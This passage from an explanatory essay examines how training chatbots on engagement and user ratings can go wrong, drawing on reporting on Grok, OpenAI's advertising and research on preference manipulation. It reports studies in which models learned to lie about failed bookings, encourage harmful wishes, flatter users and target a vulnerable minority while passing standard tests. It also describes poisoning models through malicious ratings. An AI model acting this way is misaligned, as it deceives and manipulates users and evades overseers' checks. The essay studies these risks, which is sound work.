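The audit covered a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility over periods of up to three months. The audit is therefore better evidence about what engagement-based ranking selects than about how it affects people in the long run.

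A chatbot writes for one reader at a time and sees how she responds, whereas a feed can only choose among things other people have written. Training a chatbot for engagement could therefore teach it to write whatever keeps that particular reader talking. The early experiment in which rewarding any reply made a chatbot more controversial suggests that this would include provocation.

### Grok and "user active seconds"

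Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, trailed far behind ChatGPT in popularity. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that Musk championed a new metric in meeting after meeting during 2025. The metric, "user active seconds", measured how long people spent talking to Grok. Two anonymous sources told the *Post* about it.

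Documents support part of the story. The *Post* obtained instructions for Grok's companion characters from the source code of Grok's website and verified them. xAI instructed Ani, an anime-style companion, to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". It instructed another companion to ask a fun question or tell a random story if the conversation stalled. The *Post* also has a copy of a waiver in which xAI warned staff who helped train Grok that they would encounter sexual and violent material.

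Other claims rest on accounts from former employees and people close to the company. They allege that xAI relaxed its limits on sexual material to attract users, that managers at X, its social network, ignored repeated warnings about sexual images, and that xAI's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. One person who worked on the image generator estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone. Musk and xAI did not answer the *Post*'s questions. Musk has said publicly that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that if hostile prompts get around this, xAI fixes the fault immediately.

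The images that followed are much better documented, because Grok posted them in public. In December 2025 xAI's editing tools became available to anyone with an X account. On 31 December Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The researchers used AI models to sort 525,000 of them, with some checks by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of the total, or about 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

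The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk once sued, took a random sample of 20,000 images and classed 65% as sexualised, using a broad definition that included people in swimwear. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

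The people in these pictures were often not Grok users, and many had no say in how their images were used. "I didn't give you my permission," one woman wrote on X, demanding that Grok delete an image of her. The writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a son with Musk, sued xAI. Dodds reports in *Inside Grok's pivot to porn* that one of the images at issue was based on a photograph taken when St. Clair was 14. A count of active seconds includes the person who typed the request but not the person in the photograph, and if she protests on X, her angry post probably counts as engagement too.

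Use of Grok grew, with daily downloads 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December. X's head of product claimed that the network had just had its highest engagement ever, but did not mention the images. The scandal's publicity may account for much of the increase. On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users, and the following week it barred users from asking Grok's public account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok's own app and website remained less restricted.

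It is harder to show that the pursuit of engagement caused the images. No source reports that xAI used active seconds as a reward signal. The metric seems to have influenced managers, who decided what staff should train Grok to do and which limits to keep. Ani's jealousy came from written instructions given to the model before each conversation, so it may have needed no special training. The surge of images also followed a change to the product and a post by its owner. Still, if the former employees are right, xAI loosened its limits to get people to use Grok more, despite warnings about the result.

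### Coming back for help

A defender of engagement would say that Grok shows a badly run company misusing a reasonable measure. On this view, people go back to a plumber who fixes the leak, and users of most chatbots can easily switch to a rival. OpenAI makes a version of this argument in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time is often a sign of success. It also began showing reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it thinks returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. OpenAI therefore rejects what Meta calls depth but keeps a measure close to what Meta calls breadth.

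An early experiment supports that distinction. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, worked on Chai, an app whose characters act as friends, mentors or fictional people. Their chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and a reward model picked the one to send. They tried three such reward models on separate groups of new users for 30 days. One predicted whether the user would carry on talking, one whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another, and the third whether both would happen. The changes are relative to having no reward model:

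| Reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margins of error in the last column are about 4.5 percentage points. Aiming for longer conversations lengthened them the most but did the least to bring people back. Users can work around a bad reply by asking for another, so the second reward model steered the chatbot away from replies that needed a workaround. People seem to have come back to a chatbot that gave them what they wanted on the first try.

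Users wanted a companion to chat with, however, and Chai measured no benefit to them beyond getting what they wanted. In later tests the company lengthened conversations by up to 70%. It also found that adding a one-second delay to replies shortened conversations by 3%, so engagement depends on more than what the model writes.

The clearest evidence against trusting return visits comes from ChatGPT. In the A/B test of April 2025, users were more likely to come back each day to HH, the version that OpenAI soon had to withdraw because it flattered them. About three months later, in its post defending return visits, OpenAI acknowledged the episode and said it was developing better measures of long-term usefulness.

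The defence gets better support from OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. Someone who started with recipes and now also uses it for tax questions and Spanish practice has probably found it useful. Compulsion would more likely lead to more use for the same tasks. But an average over a billion people can't reveal what is happening to the small group of very heavy users critics worry about.

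### Advertising in ChatGPT

In January 2026, shortly before it began testing advertisements, OpenAI made its promise more explicit in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026): "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It also promised that ads would not influence answers and that it would put users' trust and experience above revenue. According to a column in Advisor Perspectives (2026), the pledge about time spent is the hardest to keep.

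Ads make a free user's extra message more valuable to OpenAI because it is another chance to show an ad. Without ads, the message uses computing power and earns nothing unless the user eventually subscribes. The product reflects this trade, since OpenAI lets free users turn ads off if they accept fewer free messages a day.

The business grew quickly. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August and ran in more than 40 countries. OpenAI's software picks them using the content of the current conversation. Most campaigns are priced by the click or aimed at a result such as a sale. For those priced by the click,

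ad revenue = conversations × ads per conversation × chance of a click × price of a click

This formula doesn't include time spent. A user who spends two hours on a poem is worth less to advertisers than one who asks which mattress to buy and leaves. OpenAI could therefore keep its pledge about time spent and still have a reason to want more conversations, especially about shopping. Training ChatGPT to steer people toward such conversations would break a different promise, that ads do not influence answers. In August, OpenAI repeated that promise but not the pledge about time spent, though it said its advertising principles still guided the business.

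None of this shows that OpenAI has broken either promise, but there is worry about how long they will last. Communicate reports that Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, warned about commercial incentives in the *New York Times*, while the company's head of monetisation ranked users' trust above advertisers' interests and revenue. The incentive may become much larger, since Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030. Anthropic declared in a Super Bowl commercial that Claude will stay free of ads. Without ads, it faces no pressure from advertisers, but any company that sells subscriptions still needs its customers to come back.

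*OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave staff a new main goal in a memo on 3 December 2026. The goal is "time-discounted revenue", which means expected future income converted into its value today. A Chinese account of the memo, *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (凤凰网, 2026), adds that Brockman described the number of weekly users as a proxy for revenue, and that OpenAI still plans to increase it. He also told staff to resist business pressures that get in the way of the company's mission.

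This should weaken the incentive to train for engagement in one respect, because a law firm that pays for finished contracts has no use for long chats, and OpenAI's business revenue is growing fast. But discounting makes money worth more the sooner it arrives. At a hypothetical rate of 20% a year, a $100 payment due in three years is worth about $58 now. Brockman also wants most projects to look only about six months ahead. In January, OpenAI had listed its pledge about users' time under the heading "Long-term value", but users who slowly lose trust in a chatbot that wastes their time would cost the company little within six months.

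## When the model changes what users want

Premise 3 of the argument from revealed preference is that users' preferences exist independently of the model. This is true of many requests. Someone who needs her spreadsheet to add up wanted that before she opened the chatbot, and no answer is likely to change her mind. But a man who asks whether he was unfair to his brother may not have decided yet. He forms his view partly from the reply and then uses that view to rate it, so his thumbs-up could mean that the advice was good or only that it persuaded him.

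### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyze what happens when a system can change the preferences of the person who scores it. Most training methods assume a single reward function, a fixed rule for scoring everything the system does. In their analysis, a person has one reward function for each state of mind, and the system's actions can change which state the person is in.

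In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. His scores depend on his state of mind at the time:

| | System leaves Bob alone | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he normally is | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Seeing conspiracy theories turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If the system then leaves him alone, he goes back to normal. Suppose each step is a day and Bob rates the system daily. Over two days, leaving him alone is better. It earns 10 + 10 = 20, while showing him conspiracy theories on both days earns −100 + 100 = 0, because the normal Bob gives the first score and the converted Bob gives the second. With a third day, the totals become 30 and 100, so converting him becomes the best policy.

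Now suppose Bob gives a single rating at the end of the two days. If the system has left him alone, he scores each day at 10, for a total of 20. If it has converted him, he scores each day at 100, for a total of 200. His original objection no longer counts, so converting him earns the system a higher score within the two days. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on human judgements resembles this after-the-fact rating, because people compare answers after reading them.

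Training only has to try both policies and reinforce the one with the higher total, so the system doesn't need to understand Bob or plan against him.

A company could try to remove the incentive by training only for the next rating, so that the system gains nothing from slow persuasion. But that training would also miss slow harms, such as the trust a reader loses in the month after clicking on clickbait. The company could instead keep judging the system by the preferences Bob had on the first day. If he was a conspiracy theorist that day, the system would score best by keeping him one, and by winning him back if he began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose scores should count. They find that each rule can either reward influence people wouldn't want or make the system too cautious to be useful.

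The scores in the example are invented, so it can't show how easily a real chatbot could change a real user.

### Simulated users who could be won over

Later in 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a simple training method would find such policies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other models played the users and rated its replies, and the team repeatedly retrained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations. In four settings, the simulated users rewarded something they shouldn't have:

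| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a broken booking tool | No mention of the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

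The advice setting is the most like Bob's, because the model's early replies affected the mood the user was in when judging later ones. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup was unrealistic.

The study's most worrying result came from a version of the therapy setting in which 98% of users rewarded sound advice and only 2% rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise the 2% from details about them, encouraged their harmful wishes, and behaved properly with everyone else. A company that checked 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none from the susceptible group (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the problem.

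Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's test scores but reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to discourage people from travelling instead, which was harder for the filter to detect.

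These experiments are two years old, and the largest model in them had 27 billion parameters. The simulated users also gave far more feedback than real users, who rarely rate replies, so a deployed model would have much less evidence about what pleases a small group. Companies combine user ratings with other rewards, which might penalise the worst replies.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines misaligned behaviour that emerges when models compete for audiences, and *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) looks for ways to detect manipulation aimed at vulnerable users. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 flattered so many users that they noticed within days, but a model that flattered only one user in fifty might have escaped attention for much longer.

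### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to analyse 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer website from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They looked for conversations that could "disempower" a user by leading to false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really the user's own, or actions that conflict with the user's values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for these effects.

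Severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as Claude confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. When moderate cases are included, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had some disempowering potential, compared with under 1% of those on software.

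The false belief usually started with the user. A user suspected that colleagues or relatives were conspiring against them, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user came back with a larger claim. A rating at the end then comes from someone whose beliefs the conversation has helped strengthen.

Sharma and colleagues then sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion got a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average.

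Some users who had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude later wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In the December sample, 0.018% of conversations showed signs that someone had acted against their values in this way, and 0.048% showed signs that someone had adopted a false belief. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't always go back and say so.

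Among the rated conversations, those in which users had acted against their values were rated well below average, often because the users had realised their mistake, while those in which users had adopted false beliefs were rated above average. Ratings can therefore be useful for detecting harm that users notice. But someone who now believes that her neighbours are spying on her will probably be grateful that the chatbot confirmed it, and may rate the conversation highly.

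These results don't show that Claude raised its ratings by changing anyone's mind. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a franker one. People also choose whether to leave a rating, and those who do may not be typical. Most users in the worrying conversations were actively seeking validation or instructions, so they may have got what they already wanted. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else.

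They are similarly cautious about a rise in such conversations during 2025, which became steeper around June. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had come out shortly before, but the rise was gradual. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

High ratings affect training only if the reward reflects them, so Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and selected the answer the reward model scored highest from larger and larger sets. The frequency of disempowering answers barely changed as the sets grew. It would have risen if the reward model favoured such answers, as the raters apparently did, and fallen if the model were a good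 safeguard. The automatic grader was noisy, so the test could have missed a small effect, but this reward model clearly offered little protection.

### Advice that takes the user's side

To find out whether a chatbot changes people's judgement, researchers have to decide who gets which advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that did this with 2,405 Americans.

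The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models approved of what a user had done. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did. When readers of a Reddit forum had judged a post's writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The Decoder describes one of the study's cases, in which someone had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

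In the first two experiments, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit readers had judged to be at fault in a dispute, then read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the readers. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a franker one. The table shows how much the flattering version changed people's answers compared with the other version, in points on a seven-point scale.

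| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

In the live chats, people who got flattery felt about 25% more in the right than the others and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also rated the replies more highly, trusted the chatbot more, and were keener to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, which covers the first and third experiments, reports a gain in rated quality of about 9%. It also reports that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. That may help explain why people were less willing to make amends.

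A warm style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Neither did telling them the reply came from an AI. The flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

This is good evidence that one conversation can change what someone wants to do, at least briefly. The live conflicts were fairly minor, and nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel confident. Cheng and colleagues also compared flattering advice with frank advice, so they can't say how much of the gap came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from frankness making them less sure. And they asked about people's intentions straight after the advice, but those intentions may fade before people act on them.

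The experiments support part of Bob's story. The flattering chatbot shifted its users' judgement in their own favour, and they rated it higher. They may have done so because they now agreed with it or because they enjoyed the praise. Either way, training on their ratings would favour flattery. Asking them to rate it again a month later, once they had heard the other person's side, would help distinguish the two explanations.

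### A loop across many users

A chatbot that learns from millions of people and then advises them could also affect what a whole population believes. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this loop can entrench false beliefs. In its mathematical model, each user collects evidence about a question and also listens to the chatbot, which learns from everyone. Users treat the chatbot as an independent source, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own evidence twice. This makes them more confident, and the chatbot learns from that confidence and repeats it back to them.

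The outcome depends on

number of users × the chatbot's trust in each user × each user's trust in the chatbot

Trust of 1 means giving someone else's view as much weight as one's own, and trust of 0.1 means giving their evidence a tenth of its stated weight. If the product is above 1, the group becomes more and more confident in a wrong answer, even though its members keep collecting good evidence. With 100 users and trust of 0.1 in both directions, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so doubling either kind of trust raises it above 1. A chatbot with millions of users won't necessarily exceed this threshold, because people tend to give each person's view less weight as the crowd grows. Fact-checking and other outside sources of knowledge also counteract the loop.

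Qiu and colleagues looked for early signs of this in WildChat, using about 838,000 conversations collected over a year. They measured the diversity of the ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Diversity fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The trend in diversity turned downwards at all three points where the site switched to a newer version of a model. When the team followed the most active 1% of users, the estimated effect of new versions was negative on all six measures of diversity, but statistically significant on only two.

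Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Also, the measure covers the ideas people write about, which may differ from what they believe. Someone who starts using GPT-4 for a philosophy course might mention a narrower range of moral questions without changing their mind about any of them. A company could test the hypothesis much better by giving a new version to some randomly chosen users months before the rest.

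If the loop is real, collecting more ratings won't remove the problem, because some of next year's ratings will come from people whose opinions this year's model has shaped.

### Teaching and manipulation

Good teachers also change what people want. A girl who starts the cello because her parents insist may love it by sixteen. Tools can have the same effect, and someone who buys a bicycle may start to want different holidays. If changing preferences were always wrong, nobody could build a worthwhile tutor or therapy chatbot. Carroll and colleagues accept this and point out that the influence may be the main benefit of such systems.

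Losing a skill or relying on advice isn't necessarily harmful. People sensibly rely on doctors' advice, and Sharma and colleagues note that people who navigate by GPS have lost little of importance if they can no longer steer by the stars. In their account, such a change is harmful when it leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values.

Scores alone can't separate good influence from bad. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is lying tired on the sofa while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's scores are the same, yet many people would approve of the trainer's nudge and object to Bob's conversion.

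Asking people afterwards whether they are glad of the change is too lenient a test, because Bob is delighted once he has been converted. Carroll and colleagues suggest a much stricter test, under which the system may influence someone only if every version of that person would be at least as happy with the result as with the system doing nothing. This protects Bob, but it also forbids the trainer to nudge Diana, because she objects when she is tired, and it would probably rule out the cello lessons too.

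A better approach is to look at both how the change comes about and its results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how often a model uses manipulative tactics from whether it changes people's beliefs and behaviour, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. The distinction matters because a manipulative sales pitch can fail, and an honest warning about a loan can completely change someone's plans.

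Honesty and consent explain much of the difference between Diana and Bob. Diana may have signed up for a trainer because she expected to resist it, and it can tell her what it is doing without becoming less effective. Bob never asked anyone to change his beliefs, and the theories might stop persuading him if the system told him it was showing them to get better ratings. Users need to know what the system is optimizing for, since Cheng and colleagues' experiment suggests that a label saying the advice comes from an AI isn't enough.

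A user's earlier and later consent can conflict, though. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to forget that and order her a burger. Her first instruction may be closer to her considered preference, but she is entitled to change her mind. A sensible assistant might remind her once of the earlier instruction and then place the order.

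A teacher's success also depends on more than the pupil's approval. A cello teacher can't make a wrong note right by persuading a pupil to like it, because an examiner will still hear the mistake. A programmer rating a chatbot's code has a similar check when she can run it. Marriage advice can't be tested this way, or can be tested only years later, so a chatbot trained on ratings can earn high ones by changing what the user considers good advice.

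Some influence passes the tests of honesty and consent but is still hard to judge. A companion chatbot might encourage a shy man to talk about himself every evening, without telling him anything false, until he prefers these conversations to seeing his friends. He agreed to use it and rates it highly, as many of GPT-4o's most attached users presumably did. But he agreed to have someone to talk to, and may never have considered that he could come to want to see his friends less.

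## Whose behaviour is counted

A company that trusted every user's judgement would still have to combine those judgements, because it trains one model for many people. Premise 4 of the argument from revealed preference is that the company can combine them fairly. Suppose a chatbot has 100 users. In one week, ten of them send 100 messages each and the other 90 send one each. Those ten send 1,000 of the 1,090 messages, or about 92%. If they are programmers who want bare code, and everyone else wants explanations, training on a random sample of messages will teach the model to leave out explanations.

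### By message, by person or by need

Counting each person once reverses the result, since 90 of the 100 want explanations. It isn't obvious whether it's fairer to weight by message, which improves the average answer, or by person, which improves the average user's experience. A translator who works with the chatbot all day depends on it more than someone who tried it once. But people also send many messages because the model serves them badly. When messages are counted, someone who has to ask five times for the same table gets five times the weight of someone who got it on the first try.

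A common compromise is to cap the number of messages counted per person, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. In the example, programmers account for 100 of 190 messages (53%) with a cap of ten, but 80 of 170 (47%) with a cap of eight. The cap therefore determines which group has the majority, though an engineer might pick either number without much thought.

Neither method accounts for how much an answer matters to the person who gets it. Suppose 97 of the 100 users slightly prefer answers with emojis, and the other three are blind people whose software reads out the name of every emoji. If everyone uses the chatbot equally, counting by message and counting by person both favour emojis. But if each blind user loses 40 times as much as each of the others gains, emojis do more harm than good (120 against 97). The 40 is invented, and telemetry couldn't supply a real figure, because a thumbs-down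 looks the same whether the answer was irritating or unusable. To weight by need, the company therefore has to ask people or judge for itself whose trouble is worse.

The company wouldn't have to make this choice if users could turn emojis off in a setting. But a setting can't help when a company has only enough staff to improve either the model's Welsh or its spreadsheets, because some users will go without the improvement they need.

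### People missing from the record

Most people never rate an answer (Meta AI's users gave hearts to about one reply in a thousand), and those who do may differ from those who don't. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 200 are annoyed. If 1% of the satisfied users and 4% of the annoyed ones leave a rating, the company gets eight thumbs-up and eight thumbs-down, and its users look evenly split. If the 200 annoyed users then stop using the product, the next month's ratings will all be positive even though the answers haven't improved.

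Some users withhold feedback to protect their privacy. *Assume that “How is Claude doing this session?” is a privacy loophole* is by a blogger who pays extra for an OpenAI business account because of its stronger privacy promises, and who never clicks thumbs up or down because OpenAI may then train on the whole conversation. Users this careful about privacy have almost no influence on a model that learns from ratings.

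OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and xAI also leave business customers' conversations out of training, at least by default. This protects trade secrets and patients' records, but it means that the training data lean towards what people do on personal accounts. The people who train a model may never learn of a hospital pharmacist's retries unless the hospital complains. Before GitHub turned to its customers' data, it tested training on data from a much narrower group, Microsoft's own employees. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that programmers accepted more suggestions as a result. Suggestions that suit Microsoft's engineers may not suit a biologist who writes one script a year.

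People who don't use a chatbot can still be harmed by what it produces, as the women depicted in Grok's images were. Some of these non-users also appear in the data. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, notes that Facebook's revised privacy policy covers information that other people give Meta's AI about a user. If a man tells the chatbot about a fight with his sister, the data will include his account of her and his opinion of the advice, but not her opinion of it.

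### Feedback meant to mislead

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to learn from conversations on Twitter. Within a day, users had got it to post racist abuse and Microsoft had taken it down. Some of the worst posts were sentences that users had told Tay to repeat, so the episode is weaker evidence about learning than its reputation suggests. But it showed how quickly a small, organised group could take over a system open to everyone.

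In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues tested ways to learn from helpful users while ignoring trolls. They trained a program on users' labels to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. With only honest users, it made mistakes 4% of the time. The team then made half the users trolls. Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time, while "gaslight" trolls wrote only subtly unsafe messages and labelled them all safe.

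To find suspect labels, the team trained models on part of the data and compared their predictions with users' labels on the rest. The table shows the error rates after different kinds of cleaning:

| What the team removed | Ordinary trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 21% |
| Suspect labels | 19% | 31% |
| Users with many suspect labels | 23% | 38% |
| Both | 12% | 28% |
| Exactly the trolls' examples, known in advance | 8% | 5% |

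Judging users as well as individual labels worked best against ordinary trolls, because someone who lies once tends to lie again. Against gaslight trolls, every kind of data cleaning made results worse. The experiments were small, with about 200 messages at a time. Trolls aren't rare in practice. Crowdworkers who reviewed the public's messages to BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot, judged 31% of them to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate.

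This kind of filter is unfair to sincere minorities because it treats people who often disagree with a model's predictions as unreliable. For example, a group of friends who use a rude word affectionately would keep labelling it safe, and the filter might discard all their labels.

It also needs to know which ratings came from the same person. In *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic says it separates ratings from users' IDs before using them, and doesn't combine them with a user's other conversations. This protects privacy, but unless Anthropic does some checking before it removes the IDs, it makes trolls harder to spot and a cap on each person's influence harder to enforce.

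Even when a company has millions of users, their honest ratings may not outweigh malicious ones. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a single user, with only prompts and ratings, could change how a model behaves for everyone. The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the total. In one test, the model chose a false piece of financial news over a true statement 34% of the time before the attack, and 73% of the time after training on 100 malicious examples mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. Its general abilities hardly changed, so a standard test wouldn't have revealed the problem.

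The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. The model then repeated invented facts only if the malicious share was very large, and even with 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000 it did so just 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to spread, and with 200 malicious examples out of 2,000, the model wrote code with the chosen flaw in 60% of its answers. Hillel and colleagues used small open-weight models and simulated the feedback, and they couldn't test whatever safeguards commercial products have. Their results therefore don't show that one person can change how ChatGPT behaves, but having many users is poor protection by itself.

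A limit on ratings per person would help, since an attacker who needs 100 ratings but can give only ten from each account would need ten accounts. But each fake account becomes more useful to an attacker as a company relies more on counting by person.

### When votes become a target

Companies can also distort the count. Chatbot Arena (also called LM Arena, and now Arena) is the voting site where an early GPT-4o did so well. It scores models from head-to-head contests, using the same kind of formula that OpenAI used for its labellers' rankings. A high ranking brings publicity, so companies have a strong reason to aim for one.

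*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million contests between 243 models on Chatbot Arena and found that a few large companies had tested many private versions of their models. Meta tested 27 in one month before it released Llama 4. The site published no scores for versions that companies decided not to release. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The site had also retired 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47.

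Private testing can inflate a score by luck alone. Every score has some error because it is based on a limited number of votes. If a company tests 27 equally good versions and the typical error is five points, the top scorer will look about ten points better than it is.

Arena disputed much of this. It said that any company could test private versions, that it had published this policy in March 2024, and that the advantage was small (about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes) and faded as new votes came in. Eleven points would turn an even contest into one the model wins 51.6% of the time. Arena also objected that open models made up 40.9% of the contests, not 8.8%. The two sides mostly agree on the facts here. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from open-weight ones (29.7%), which together make up 38.6%.

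The dispute about training is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result shows nothing about human votes. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but ArenaHard's questions come from Arena's visitors, and practice on similar questions plainly helped. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

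New votes correct for luck, but not for a version that voters really do prefer. Meta entered an experimental Llama 4 model that reached second place. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that it gave longer, more engaging answers than the version Meta released to the public, and used many more emojis. Willison (2025) quotes the organisers' complaint that Meta should have made clear it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". Yet The Decoder reports that when Singh and colleagues published their criticisms a few weeks later, the organisers replied that it is "a positive thing" if private testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences.

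Whether it is positive depends on what voters can judge. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how well answers persuade typical users asking typical questions, not how well a model does long tasks with real consequences. If so, a company that tests 27 versions will tend to pick the most persuasive one.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, promises a public list of retired models and marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release. Singh and colleagues also asked for a fixed limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time, and for the publication of every score, but Arena adopted neither proposal. Arena also gives companies conversations from their private tests to help them improve their models,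 so a company that tests more versions still gets more data to learn from.

### Whether using a product is agreeing to train it

People go to Arena to vote, but most people go to a chatbot for an answer, and many won't know that their questions can become training data. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default, that some offered no way to opt out, and that four appeared to include children's chats. People rarely read privacy policies, and OpenAI's rules were spread over at least six documents.

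Accounts of Anthropic's practice at that time conflict. heise online's *Opt-out required* reports that the company had differed from others by not training on consumer chats until it changed its terms in August 2025. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to decide whether to allow this training. After that date, they had to choose a setting to keep using Claude. If they allowed training, Anthropic would keep their new and resumed chats for five years instead of 30 days.

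Making people choose is better than changing a default they may never notice. GitHub changed the default instead, announcing in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April it would train on what individual Copilot users typed and received unless they opted out.

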